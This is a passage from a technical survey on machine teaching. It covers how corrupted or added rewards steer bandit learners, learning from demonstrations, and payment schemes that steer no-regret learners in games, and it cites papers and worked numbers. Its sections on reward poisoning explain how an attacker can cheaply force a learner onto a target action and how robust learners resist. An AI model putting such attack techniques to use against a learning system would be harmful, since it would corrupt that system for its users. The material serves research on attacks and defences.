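Ma and Zhou also prove that any method that works on every learner with regret of order T^α must have a cost of at least order T^α in some task. Their method's cost therefore has the best possible growth rate when the target always gives at least ρ. When the target can give 0, the lower bound for learners like Exp3 is of order √T, while the upper bound for their method is of order T^(3/4).

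### Learners built to tolerate false rewards

Lykouris and others in 2018, and Gupta and others in 2019, designed bandit learners that keep their regret low even if someone corrupts some of the rewards. Liu and Shroff attribute the apparent conflict with the small attacks above to timing. The robust learners face an attacker who has to alter the rewards of all the actions before the learner chooses one. In the two-action case, such an attacker could not know when the learner would choose the rival, so they would have to lower the rival's reward by 0.6 on every step, a total of 6,000 over 10,000 steps. A teacher who sees the choice first alters the reward only when the learner has chosen the rival, so the changes add up to 60 for the √T learner.

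A learner can also defend itself against an attacker who moves second, at a price. Ma and Zhou test ExpRb, a version of Exp3 by Yang and others (2020) that assumes that the total change to its rewards will not exceed a budget Φ. In the unaltered rewards, its regret is at most on the order of

√(K · log K · T) + K · Φ · log T.

Suppose there are two actions, T is 10,000 and Φ is 100. Leaving out constants, the bound is about 1,960. Each choice of the target loses 0.5 compared with the rival, so a teacher who stays within the budget can get the learner to choose the target on at most about 3,900 steps. The √T learner would choose the target 9,900 times at a cost of 60.

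The guarantee no longer applies once the teacher exceeds the budget. In the simulated task where the target gave 0.5 and the rival gave 1, Ma and Zhou's method sets no budget. The table shows the results over a million steps.

| Learner | Change it was built to tolerate | Share of steps on target | Total change by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | about 14,500 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | about 17,300 |
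| ExpRb | about 15,800 | 89.7% | about 103,000 |
| ExpRb | about 251,000 | 63.2% | about 368,000 |

In every case, the teacher's cost exceeded the level the learner was designed to tolerate. Influencing the most tolerant learner cost 25 times as much as influencing Exp3, and that learner still took more than a third of its steps off target.

The results would be the same for a helpful teacher. Suppose a misleading article gets the most clicks in a recommendation system, and an editor alters the rewards to promote an accurate one. A tolerant learner treats the correction as corruption and resists it as strongly as it would a harmful change. If the accurate article already had the most clicks, tolerance would not hinder the editor, but there would be little need for the editor to intervene.

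The learner also gives up some of its own performance. With a budget of 251,000, its regret bound is several million, which is more than it could lose in a million steps, so it has no useful guarantee even if nobody alters its rewards. To benefit from honest corrections and still resist false ones, a learner must distinguish them by something other than their size.

Low regret may not be the right protection. Ma and Zhou give an example in which one action earns 0.01 more than another on each of T = 10,000 steps. Always choosing the worse action loses only 100, which is √T, so a learner could do this without violating a typical regret guarantee. A seller whose product is the worse action gains a lot from having it shown every time, and a learner designed only to recover low regret may not prevent this.

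### Learners that reason about the teacher

All of these learners treat an altered reward as an ordinary one, but a learner that knows someone is altering its rewards can also try to infer why.

If the learner expects help, the lesson can be much shorter. Suppose there are ten actions, and the learner knows that the teacher penalises every action except the target. If the learner can recognise a penalty, each one rules out an action, so it can identify the target after at most nine penalties. At 0.6 per penalty, the total cost is at most 5.4, however long the learner goes on acting. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola et al., 2019) treats the teacher as a planner and gives the learner a model of that planning.

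But this learner is also easier to deceive, because a saboteur could send it the same nine penalties. It may also mistake a poor reward that a good action gives by chance for a penalty from the teacher, and then never take that action again.

A learner that expects an attack can look for signs of one. The smallest attack in the two-action case leaves the rival 0.1 below the target, so the learner sees rewards of 0.4 for the target and 0.3 for the rival. If it knows that attackers work this way and that rewards never exceed 1, it can infer that the rival's true reward may be anything from 0.3 to 1. Choosing the target could therefore lose it up to 0.6 per step, while choosing the rival could lose it at most 0.1. A learner that minimizes its largest possible loss picks the rival, and the attack fails.

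With this defence, the learner loses 0.1 per step whenever the rewards are genuine, and it also ignores a tutor who uses the same penalties. An attacker who learns about the defence can choose a less recognisable margin. Banihashem and others have worked on defences of this general kind, which *When Can You Poison Rewards?* groups under robust training and detection.

### Learners that infer a reward from demonstrations

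A learner that watches demonstrations has no rewards for the teacher to alter, so the cost is the number of demonstrations. Many such learners use inverse reinforcement learning, meaning they look for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices. The best demonstration for these learners rules out as many incorrect reward functions as possible.

A delivery robot has to cross yards where each step costs 1 and each muddy square costs an extra m. The teacher knows that m is 3, but the robot doesn't. In one yard, a dry route takes six steps, and a shortcut takes four steps and crosses one muddy square. The dry route costs 6 and the shortcut costs 7, so the teacher demonstrates the dry route. The robot can infer that 6 ≤ 4 + m, so m is at least 2. In another yard, the shortcut is the same but the dry route takes nine steps, so the teacher demonstrates the shortcut. The robot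 can infer that 4 + m ≤ 9, so m is at most 5.

Every value from 2 to 5 explains both demonstrations and leads to the same routes in both yards. Brown and Niekum (2019) call the set of rewards under which a policy is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps and muddy squares, the class of a policy π contains all the weights w for which

w · (μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

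in every state s and for every action b. Here μ(s, b) is the total amount of each feature that the learner can expect if it takes b in s and then follows π, with later amounts discounted. Each inequality cuts away some of the possible weights.

Choosing demonstrations then becomes a set-cover problem. The teacher lists the inequalities it wants to convey and drops any that follow from others. For example, "m is at least 1" adds nothing once the robot knows that m is at least 2. One demonstration may convey several inequalities, so the teacher looks for the fewest demonstrations that together convey them all. Set cover is NP-hard, so in practice the teacher repeatedly picks the demonstration that conveys the most inequalities still missing. Zhang and colleagues note that Walsh and Goschin had already found in 2012 that optimal teaching by demonstration is NP-hard. Cakmak and Lopes worked on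 choosing informative demonstrations of sequential tasks in the same year.

The method assumes that teacher and learner describe the world with the same features. Suppose the robot cannot detect mud but can measure slopes, and in the first yard the muddy square is on a slope. The robot sees the teacher avoid the shortcut and concludes that slopes are harmful. It will then choose the right route in that yard but avoid dry slopes elsewhere. Further demonstrations may show that slopes are harmless, but they can't teach the robot to avoid mud it cannot detect. Haug and others (2018) studied such mismatches in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. As their title suggests, a teacher can also give the learner new features, which might mean adding a mud sensor to this robot.

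### Several environments and several kinds of feedback

The robot learned a lower limit for m in one yard and an upper limit in another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that a single environment can leave the reward uncertain, however much feedback the teacher gives there. In a yard without mud, for example, every possible value of m fits all the feedback. More generally, the proof uses a combination of features that is the same for every route in one environment but differs between routes in another. Changing the reward for this combination doesn't affect any choice in the first environment but can reverse a choice in the second.

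The same work compares demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the teacher says which of two routes is better. In a correction, the teacher improves a route the robot has just taken. In an emergency stop, the teacher halts the robot, which implies that staying put is better than going on. With five items of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstrated route is better than all the alternatives from the same start, so it gives many inequalities, while each item of the other kinds gives only one.

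With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed down the reward most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any two routes, including two bad ones, which demonstrations never do. If the teacher says that a muddy shortcut is better than a dry detour with four extra steps, the robot learns that m is at most 4, even if a third route is better than both.

The work also includes a proof that unlimited comparisons always leave fewer possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, provided that at least one comparison adds new information. But the proof does not account for ties. If m were exactly 2, the two routes in the first yard would be equally good, and a teacher who demonstrated both would reveal the value of m. The proof uses only strict preferences, so its comparisons would leave that pair unranked and might not determine m exactly.

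To teach across environments, the method first chooses a small set of environments that together can convey all the inequalities, then chooses the feedback within them. Both stages use greedy set cover. The simulations used 50 small grids and 50 mazes with lava, with a fifth of each reserved for testing. With the method's feedback, the learner lost no reward in the unseen grids and almost none in the unseen mazes. With the same amount of randomly chosen feedback, it did worse in every case.

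The method needed few environments, using an average of 4.3 grids when it taught by demonstration and 12 mazes when it taught by emergency stops, the most for any kind of feedback. When the feedback was random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons in the mazes. A stop usually came just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random routes seldom differed in how much lava they crossed.

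These results show that careful selection is better than random selection, but the experiments varied the choice of environments and feedback together, so they do not show how much each contributed. The simulated teacher also had access to the true reward and never made a mistake. A teacher who sometimes demonstrated the wrong route would give the learner inequalities that excluded the correct reward.

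### Demonstration, reinforcement and learning alone

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning alone takes the most experience, teaching by reward takes less, and demonstration takes the least. The table gives the bounds they cite, for an environment with 10 states (S), four actions (A) and episodes of 10 steps (H). Where the goal is a nearly optimal policy, δ = 1 means the policy's total reward per episode is within 1 of the best possible, which is at most 10.

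| How the learner learns | Goal | Bound, without constants | Iterations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (UCB-B) | Nearly optimal policy | H³SA/δ² | 40,000 |
| From rewards, all states easy to reach | Exact target policy | HSA | 400 |
| From demonstrations along real routes | Nearly optimal policy | SH²/δ | 1,000 |
| From demonstrations in any state | Exact target policy | S | 10 |

Learning alone takes so long because the learner has to tell small differences in reward from noise. Halving δ quadruples the time this takes. A teacher already knows which actions are right and can make its rewards as large and clear as necessary, so δ doesn't appear in the bound for teaching by reward. The learner still has to try wrong actions before the teacher can discourage them, so the bound grows with A. A demonstrator shows the learner the right action, so the bound for teaching by demonstration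 doesn't depend on A or δ.

Yet in the example, demonstrations along real routes take more iterations than rewards. Under the formulas, demonstrations take fewer only if H/δ is less than A. This doesn't mean that rewards are better, because the two bounds describe different teachers and different goals. The demonstration bound comes from research on imitation learning, where the demonstrator performs the task rather than choosing the most useful states to show. The reward bound assumes a teacher who plans every step.

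A fairer comparison gives both teachers the same freedom to plan and the same goal, the exact target policy. A demonstrator can walk to each state and show the right action there, which takes at most one episode per state, or 100 steps. In the earlier Q-learning example, where the hardest state was five moves away, a teacher using rewards needed on the order of 400 steps if the learner never explored at random and about 680 if it explored a tenth of the time. The demonstrator avoids the extra steps because it chooses its own moves on the way. But if each move succeeds only half the time, the demonstrator has to repeat failed moves, and its total could rise to about 3,200 steps, compared with about 21,700 for the teacher using rewards.

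This calculation assumes that the learner knows which moves to copy. The route to a distant state may include actions that the target policy would not take, and a learner that copied them would learn the wrong policy. A teacher who, like the dog trainer, can't perform the task with the learner's own actions may have to use rewards even though they take longer.

Teaching by reward is not always faster than learning alone, because teaching the exact policy can take exponentially long when some states are hard to reach, as in the peacock MDP.

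These counts also apply to a single environment. A robot that has copied the right action in each of 10 states has nothing to copy in a new yard, but one that has inferred from two demonstrations that m is between 2 and 5 can still choose between a dry detour and a shortcut with one muddy square. It can choose wrongly only if the detour adds between 2 and 5 steps.

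## How can payments steer several learners at once?

So far, the teacher has had only one learner. When several learners share a game, each one's reward depends on what the others do, so a teacher who changes one learner's behaviour also changes what the rest learn from. This complicates teaching, but it also helps a teacher who can only make payments, because the teacher can promise money that it no longer owes once every learner behaves as it wants.

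Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) define the steering problem in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. The learners play the same game for T rounds, and in each round the teacher may add a payment of zero or more to any learner's reward. The teacher's target is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Steering succeeds if play comes to match the target and the average payment goes to zero. The teacher knows the game and a sublinear bound on each learner's regret, with payments included in the rewards, but nothing else about how the learners learn.

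### Promising money without paying it

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. If both choose Stag, each earns 1. Hare always earns 0.5, and a hunter who chooses Stag alone earns nothing. Both choosing Stag and both choosing Hare are equilibria. Stag is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than half the time, so two learners that start out mostly choosing Hare will each earn more from Hare. Zhang, Farina and colleagues simulated a sequential version of this game from four starting points, and the learners reached the Hare equilibrium from three of them.

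Now suppose the teacher promises 0.6 to any hunter who chooses Stag while the partner chooses Hare.

| | Partner chooses Stag | Partner chooses Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Stag is now dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Each time a learner chooses Hare, its regret grows by at least 0.1. If its regret over T rounds is at most √T, it chooses Hare at most 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds. The teacher pays a learner only when its partner chooses Hare, so each learner receives at most 600, or 0.06 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit rises to 6,000 in total but falls to 0.006 per round. The teacher owes nothing once both learners always choose Stag.

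This works because the target is already an equilibrium. With a single learner, an equilibrium is the learner's best action, so the parent in the earlier example had to pay for homework every afternoon. In the stag hunt, the payments only have to move the learners from one equilibrium to another, and then each learner's own reward keeps it there.

The idea of owing nothing when everyone plays the target comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz, who introduced k-implementation in 2003. The teacher promises payments that make a chosen combination of actions dominant for every player, and k is the amount the teacher pays when everyone plays that combination. Zhang, Farina and colleagues explain that k is zero for every Nash equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the teacher can promise 1 to each player who follows the target while someone else does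 not, which covers anything the player could have earned by another action.

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that players choose a dominant action even if another action is just as good, but a no-regret learner might not. Suppose Hare also paid 1, and the teacher promised 1 for choosing Stag alone. Both actions would then always earn 1, and a learner could choose Hare forever without any regret. To break the tie, the teacher adds a small bonus α every time a learner follows the target.

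The size of the bonus involves a compromise. With a regret of R after T rounds, each learner departs from the target in at most a share R/(αT) of them. With two learners, the average payment to each is then at most

α + R/(αT),

where the first term is the bonus and the second covers the rounds in which the partner departs. If R is 100 and T is 10,000, a bonus of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A bonus of 0.05 gives 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, because the learners take longer to settle, and a bonus of 0.2 also gives 0.25, because the teacher pays it in nearly every round. The best α is √(R/T), which is T^(−1/4) when R is √T. The average payment and the distance from the target then both shrink at this rate. The teacher who had to raise the target's reward for Exp3 in the last section faced the same compromise, and its total cost also grew like T^(3/4).

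### Why a fixed budget runs out

The teacher's total payments grew with T in both examples. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable, because for any fixed budget there is a number of rounds over which steering can fail.

The same argument applies to the stag hunt. Suppose the teacher can spend 30 in total. To draw a hunter away from the Hare equilibrium, it has to promise more than 0.5 to a lone Stag player. The hunters could collect this payment by having one choose Stag while the other chooses Hare, and then both return to Hare. The teacher runs out of money after at most 60 such rounds. A regret bound of 2√T allows 60 bad rounds from round 900 onwards, if no round adds more than 1 to the regret. Once the money is gone, both hunters can choose Hare forever without adding to their regret, since Hare is the best reply to Hare.

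Ordinary learning algorithms are unlikely to behave this way. But the teacher can't rule it out, because it knows only that the learners have low regret, which is true of these hunters too. A teacher who knew more about the algorithm might need only a fixed budget.

### When the teacher sees only what happens

In the stag hunt, the teacher sees both choices after every round. But many games have several moves, and one player's move can determine whether another gets to move. If the hunters chose in turn and the hunt ended when the first chose Hare, the teacher wouldn't learn whether the second would have chosen Stag.

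Zhang, Farina and colleagues first consider a teacher with full feedback, which sees every learner's complete strategy, including what the learner would have done in situations that did not arise. This teacher pays each learner

bonus for following the target + (reward if the others had followed the target − actual reward) + an amount that keeps the payment from being negative.

The learner cannot affect the last amount. The middle term, called sandboxing, offsets the effect of the other learners' actions, so each learner faces the same choice as if everyone else were already following the target. Since the target is an equilibrium, following it is then at least as good as any alternative, and the bonus makes it strictly better. No payment needs to exceed 3, and the rate is again T^(−1/4).

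A teacher with trajectory feedback sees only the moves that the players make. For this teacher, no fixed cap on the payment per round is high enough for every game. The proof uses a stag hunt with n hunters. Each round is one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In n of these cases, one hunter plays alone and earns 0.5 for Hare or nothing for Stag. In the remaining case, all the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one. If any hunter chooses Hare, the hunt ends immediately and nobody earns anything, but if they all choose Stag, each earns 1. The hunters can't tell which case they are in.

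Suppose everyone chooses Hare, and the teacher wants one hunter to switch to Stag. The teacher could pay that hunter for choosing Stag alone, but this case would keep coming up after everyone had switched, so the payments would never end. The only other useful time to pay is when the hunter starts the group hunt with Stag and the next hunter answers with Hare. That happens with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), while the hunter gives up 0.5 with probability 1/(n + 1). The payment therefore has to exceed n/2, which is 1.5 for three hunters and 50 for a hundred. Under any fixed limit on the payment, a large enough group can stay at Hare, or keep collecting payments, with no regret.

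The solution is to let the largest payment grow with T. If every learner follows the target, the teacher pays each one a small bonus α. If any learner departs from it, the teacher pays a large amount P to each learner that still followed it. Zhang, Farina and colleagues let α shrink like T^(−1/8) and P grow like T^(1/8). The large payments become rare fast enough that the average payment falls like T^(−1/8), and the distance from the target falls faster, like T^(−1/4).

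The table gives the rates for learners with regret of order √T. It also includes a teacher who has a goal, such as the highest total reward, but must work out the best equilibrium while steering. The last column shows how many times longer the game must last to halve the bound.

| Target | What the teacher sees | Rate | Extra rounds to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Full strategies, or a game with one simultaneous move | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
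| Known in advance | Only the moves played, in a sequential game | T^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Worked out along the way | Full strategies, or a game with one simultaneous move | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Worked out along the way | Only the moves played, in a sequential game | Open problem | |

(The paper's introduction gives the T^(−1/8) rate for full feedback, but the theorem is for trajectory feedback.) These rates are slow. Without the constants, which grow with the size of the game, T^(−1/8) is still 0.1 after 100 million rounds.

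### Why some targets need advice

In some games, the best equilibrium requires the players to choose at random. Suppose two learners each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A third player, who has no choice to make, loses 10 whenever the learners match. The best equilibrium for the group is for each learner to toss a fair coin, so that they match only half the time.

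Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments alone cannot bring this about at a vanishing average cost. Two learners that always choose A have no regret. To change their behavior, the teacher must promise one of them more than 2 for switching to B, because switching lowers its reward from 1 to −1. It must make a similar promise to break the pattern when both always choose B. The learners can then have no regret by playing an equilibrium of the game that includes these promises. In every round, they either match or have a substantial chance of collecting a large payment, so the teacher cannot get the outcome it wants at low cost.

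Private advice solves the problem. The teacher tosses a separate coin for each learner to decide whether to recommend A or B. If the other learner obeys its own advice, A and B are equally good, so a small bonus for obeying makes it the better choice. "Do what the teacher recommends" is now a single fixed strategy in a larger game that includes the advice, so all the earlier results apply to it. The teacher can therefore steer learners to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a broad class that covers everything a well-informed adviser could get players to do when obeying is in their interest.

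This works even if the learners do not trust the teacher. They follow its advice only because they have learned that doing so benefits them. In a scheme that Balcan and others published in 2014, by contrast, the players who receive advice follow it at first even when it is against their interest, according to Zhang, Farina and colleagues.

### Steering in simulated games

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the method for trajectory feedback, with advice, on four kinds of game: a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a game between a smuggler and a sheriff, a small version of Battleship, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The learners used CFR+, a no-regret algorithm designed for games like poker. The teacher calculated the best equilibrium in advance and made no payments in the first 10 rounds.

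The theoretical values for the two payments were too extreme to use, so the researchers kept P constant and adjusted the bonus according to how far the learners were from the target at the time. In most cases, a P of 8 or less was enough to bring the learners to the exact target in a finite number of rounds. A larger P made them converge faster but cost more.

So steering can be much faster than the bounds suggest, and a constant limit on payments can be enough in games not designed to defeat it. However, the learners in these four games used only CFR+. Only the stag hunt simulations used other algorithms: multiplicative weights (which gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have earned most) and a variant of Exp3.

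### Why the teacher cannot simply search for the right price

The discussion so far assumes that the teacher knows every player's rewards. In a game with one simultaneous move, the teacher can set the payments without this knowledge, because promising 1 plus the bonus works for any rewards between 0 and 1. But it needs to know the rewards to choose a target. If the target is not an equilibrium, some learner will always have a reason to switch actions unless it is paid to stay, so the payments can never shrink to zero.

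*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a teacher can discover the learners' preferences. For example, a single learner might value action A at 0.2 and action B at −0.2, and the teacher wants to find the difference of 0.4. An obvious method is to use binary search to find the lowest payment for B at which the learner switches.

This fails because earlier payments still affect the learner's choices. Suppose the teacher offers 1 per round for B for the first 100 rounds. B then earns 0.8 a round and A earns 0.2, so B builds up a lead of 60. The teacher then lowers the offer to 0.2, which is too little because B now earns 0 and A still earns 0.2. A learner that chooses by total reward, such as multiplicative weights, will mostly choose B until A catches up, which takes 300 rounds. A teacher who watches for only 100 rounds will conclude that 0.2 is enough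 to make B attractive.

Waiting longer does not always solve the problem. A learner that adapts well to changing payments may have done better than any fixed action would have, which makes its regret negative. If its regret is −50, it can rise by 50 before the no-regret guarantee constrains the learner's actions, and the teacher cannot see how much further it can rise.

### Reading preferences from a zero-sum game

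The method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues treats the payments as moves in a zero-sum game, in which the teacher tries to make the learner's total reward as small as possible. The payments for the actions must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1, so the teacher can lower one only by raising another. After each round, the teacher lowers the payment for the action the learner chose and raises the others. It can do this without knowing the learner's preferences.

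In the example, both payments start at 1, so A earns 1.2 and B earns 0.8. Suppose the learner starts with A and then always chooses the action that would have earned more in total over the past rounds. Each time it chooses A, the teacher lowers A's payment by 0.05 and raises B's by 0.05. In round 5, the payments are 0.8 and 1.2, and both actions earn exactly 1. The learner keeps choosing A through round 9, when the payments are 0.6 and 1.4, because A built up a lead in the earlier rounds.

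The learner has overshot, as it did in the binary search, but this time it does no harm. Over the nine rounds, the average payment was 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. Subtracting 1 gives −0.2 and 0.2, the negatives of the learner's values. The payments have to go too far in one direction long enough to cancel A's lead, and this also corrects the average.

The general proof assumes only that the teacher and the learner both have low regret. The teacher could have offered 1 − u for every action in every round, where u is the learner's value for that action, and the learner would then have earned exactly 1 per round. A teacher with low regret therefore keeps the learner's average reward from rising much above 1. If the average payment for some action were well above 1 − u, the learner could have earned well over 1 per round by always choosing that action, so the learner's regret would be large. Therefore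 no average payment can be much above 1 − u, and because the payments always add up to the same amount, none can be much below it either.

This reveals only the differences between a learner's values. A learner with values of 0.7 and 0.3 would behave exactly like one with values of 0.2 and −0.2, and the same payments would steer both.

For a learner with m actions and a regret of at most C√T, the teacher can find the values to within ε in a number of rounds on the order of

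(m³ + C²m²)/ε².

Halving the error ε takes four times as many rounds. No method can avoid this, because a learner can act as if its values were slightly different without exceeding its regret bound. If C is 1 and the teacher wants an error of at most 0.01, it needs at least C²/(4ε²) = 2,500 rounds.

### Learning the preferences of a group

With several learners, the value of one learner's action also depends on what the others do, so to study one learner, the teacher has to keep the others' actions fixed. It sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays them 2 for taking it, which is more than they could gain from the game itself. The learner under study receives a special signal, and the teacher adjusts that learner's payments as before. The teacher repeats this for every learner and every combination of the others' actions.

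In the stag hunt, this takes four lessons. While the second hunter chooses Stag, the average payments to the first settle near 0.75 for Stag and 1.25 for Hare, which shows that Stag is worth 0.5 more to the first hunter. While the second hunter chooses Hare, the two averages are reversed, so Hare is worth 0.5 more. The other two lessons repeat this with the hunters' roles swapped.

The signals also keep each learner's memory of one stage from interfering with another. This requires each learner to have low regret on the rounds with each signal separately, not just over all rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a learner could achieve this by running a separate copy of its algorithm for each signal. A teacher could make binary search work in the same way, using a new signal for each price, but that would take somewhat more rounds than the zero-sum method.

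Let M be the number of possible combinations of actions. The number of rounds is at most a polynomial in M and C, divided by ε². For n learners, it must be at least close to nM · log(1/ε). Two hunters have four combinations, but 20 learners with two actions each have more than a million. In the worst case, the total payment grows about as fast as the number of rounds, so learning about a large group this way is expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether a teacher could steer a group without learning all of its preferences.

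### When it is worth paying forever

A teacher may want an outcome that is not an equilibrium and be willing to keep paying for it. Suppose the learner values A at 0.2 and B at −0.2, while the teacher gains 0.5 from A and 1 from B in each round. Paying 0.4 for B leaves the teacher with 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get from A, so it should go on paying. If A were worth 0.7 to the teacher, it would do better to pay nothing and accept A.

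Zhang, Chen and colleagues extend this calculation to groups using what they call a correlated equilibrium with payments. The teacher draws a combination of recommendations at random, tells each learner only its own part, and promises payments that may depend on both the recommendations and the actions. This is an equilibrium if no learner can gain by disobeying. The best equilibrium for the teacher gives it the highest average gain after payments, written F*. A teacher who knows the game can find this equilibrium by linear programming.

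Linking payments to recommendations can lower the teacher's cost. In one example, two players each choose X or Y. The first wants their actions to differ, and the second wants them to match. The teacher will pay any amount to prevent both players from choosing X, and it recommends the other three combinations equally often. When it recommends Y to the first player and X to the second, the second player would rather choose Y, so the teacher pays it 1 for obeying. The average cost is 1/3. If the teacher instead promised 1 whenever that combination occurred, the second player would also choose X when told to choose Y, hoping to be paid. No scheme that ignores the recommendations can bring the average cost down to 1/3.

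F* is the most a teacher can guarantee in the long run. Against some no-regret learners, even a teacher who knows the whole game cannot exceed F* by more than a vanishing amount per round. A teacher who starts without knowing the learners' preferences can still get within order T^(−1/4) of F*. The teacher first learns the preferences, then calculates the best equilibrium and steers the learners to it, paying slightly more to allow for errors in the estimates. Against some learners, a teacher can earn more than this kind of benchmark even without payments.

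### Steering a large population

A teacher cannot study every combination of actions when there are thousands of learners. A mean-field game avoids this problem by treating the learners as interchangeable, so that each one's reward depends only on how the population is spread over states and actions. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies a teacher who wants such a population to behave in a certain way but does not know which states the learners' actions lead to. In each round, the teacher sees how the population is distributed and follows one randomly chosen member.

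Suppose drivers at a junction have no preference between two roads, and the teacher wants half of them on each, but 80% currently go left. Under Widmer and colleagues' rule, the teacher pays nothing for going left and 0.6 for going right, an average cost of 0.12 per driver. When the split reaches 60 to 40, the payment for going right falls to 0.2 and the average cost to 0.08. At an even split, both payments are zero. The payments depend only on the current and target proportions at each junction, so the teacher can use the rule without knowing where the roads go.

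But the teacher does need to know where the roads go to decide which proportions are best. It therefore explores optimistically, as a UCB learner does. It picks the most favourable road map consistent with what it has seen and steers the drivers towards the best policy for that map. If the map is wrong, the drivers' journeys provide the data to correct it.

Since the target changes, the learners must adapt quickly. The learner in the binary search lost 60 by choosing B for 300 rounds after B had stopped being worthwhile, yet its earlier success kept its regret over the whole game low. To limit such delays, Widmer and colleagues assume that the learners have low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every stretch of rounds and not just over the whole game. Simple methods such as online gradient descent achieve this. The teacher also changes its target only when it has doubled its data on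 some action, so the number of changes grows only logarithmically with T.

If the learners have no preferences of their own and their adaptive regret is of order √T, the total payment and the total shortfall from the best outcome both grow like T^(3/4). The averages per round therefore fall like T^(−1/4), the same rate as for a small group in a game that the teacher knows.

If the learners do have preferences, the teacher estimates them as well and pays to cancel them out. The payments may then never fade, because the best pattern for the teacher may not be an equilibrium. Widmer and colleagues prove only that the total cost exceeds that of a baseline by a sublinear amount. The baseline tops up every action to the highest possible reward, which can be wasteful. If the target action earns 0.6, the alternative earns 0.5 and the highest possible reward is 1, the baseline pays 0.4 per step forever,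 even though the learners would stay at the target without payment. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper payment schemes may exist.

In 2024, Huang et al. and Canyakmaz et al. studied how to steer small groups of learners. According to Widmer et al., both papers assumed that the learners were memoryless, like the Markov learner described earlier. No-regret learners with long memories may not satisfy this assumption.

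### Taxes that pay for subsidies

Some teachers can charge learners as well as pay them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who sets taxes and subsidies for agents that share an environment, such as countries whose emissions add to the same stock of pollution. In a linear-quadratic game, the environment changes in proportion to the agents' actions, and each agent's loss grows with the square of the gap between the outcome and what the agent wants.

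In a simplified case with one firm and one period, the firm wants to emit 3 units, and emitting u units costs it (u − 3)². A tax of p per unit makes it choose u = 3 − p/2. If the best level for society is 2, the planner sets a tax of 2 per unit, and the firm pays 4 in total. The planner can return the 4 as a fixed rebate, which does not affect the firm's choice because it does not depend on u. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a planner who knows every agent's preferences can always bring the whole group to the social optimum in this way, with taxes and subsidies that add up to zero.

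This saves money differently from the stag hunt, where the payments vanish. Here the firm pays its tax in every period and would return to 3 units without it. The budget balances because the money comes back, so the target does not need to be an equilibrium of the original game.

A planner that does not know the preferences can estimate them by varying the tax slightly. If the cost were k(u − 3)² with k unknown, and raising the tax from 2 to 2.2 lowered emissions by 0.1, the planner could infer that k is 1. In the method of Zhang, Li and colleagues, the planner sets the incentives that would be right under its current estimates, plus small random changes that shrink over time. After each season, it updates the estimates and corrects for the bias from noisy observations.

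The average loss to society, compared with a fully informed planner, goes to zero, and so does the average surplus or deficit. The speed depends on n, the number of quantities that describe the environment. With the best schedule for the random changes, and leaving out a very slowly growing factor, the bound on the average loss after H seasons falls like

H^(−1/(2n + 1)).

Halving the bound takes 8 times as many seasons with one quantity but 2,048 times as many with five, because small changes in the incentives have to reveal more about how the agents respond to each part of the environment.

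Unlike the learners in the rest of this section, the agents in this model play the equilibrium of the game with the new incentives from the first day of every season, so the planner never has to account for lingering effects of earlier taxes. A firm that adjusted its emissions gradually would respond to each change with a delay, and a planner who ignored the delay could misjudge the firm's preferences, as the teacher did in the binary search.

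## How far can a player influence another player's learning through its own play?

In the stag hunt, the teacher stood outside the game and promised payments to get both hunters to choose Stag. A teacher that is one of the hunters doesn't need payments. It can choose Stag in every round, so the learner earns 1 from Stag and 0.5 from Hare. Each choice of Hare then adds 0.5 to the learner's regret. If that regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, the learner chooses Hare at most 200 times. The teacher earns nothing in those rounds and 1 in all the others.

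How much a teacher can gain through its own moves depends on how the learner uses its past experience.

### The value of commitment

Suppose the teacher chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the table gives the teacher's reward, then the learner's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top always earns the teacher 1 more than Bottom, so in a single round the teacher would choose Top, the learner would choose Left, and both would earn 1. But if the teacher could commit to Bottom, the learner would choose Right and the teacher would earn 2. The teacher would do better still by committing to choose between Top and Bottom with a fair coin toss. Left and Right would then be equally good for the learner, and if the learner chose Right, the teacher would earn 2.5 on average.

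This is the Stackelberg value of the game, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other player responds best:

V = max over strategies α and responses b of u(α, b), where b is a best response to α.

Here u is the teacher's average reward, α may be random, and ties go in the teacher's favour.

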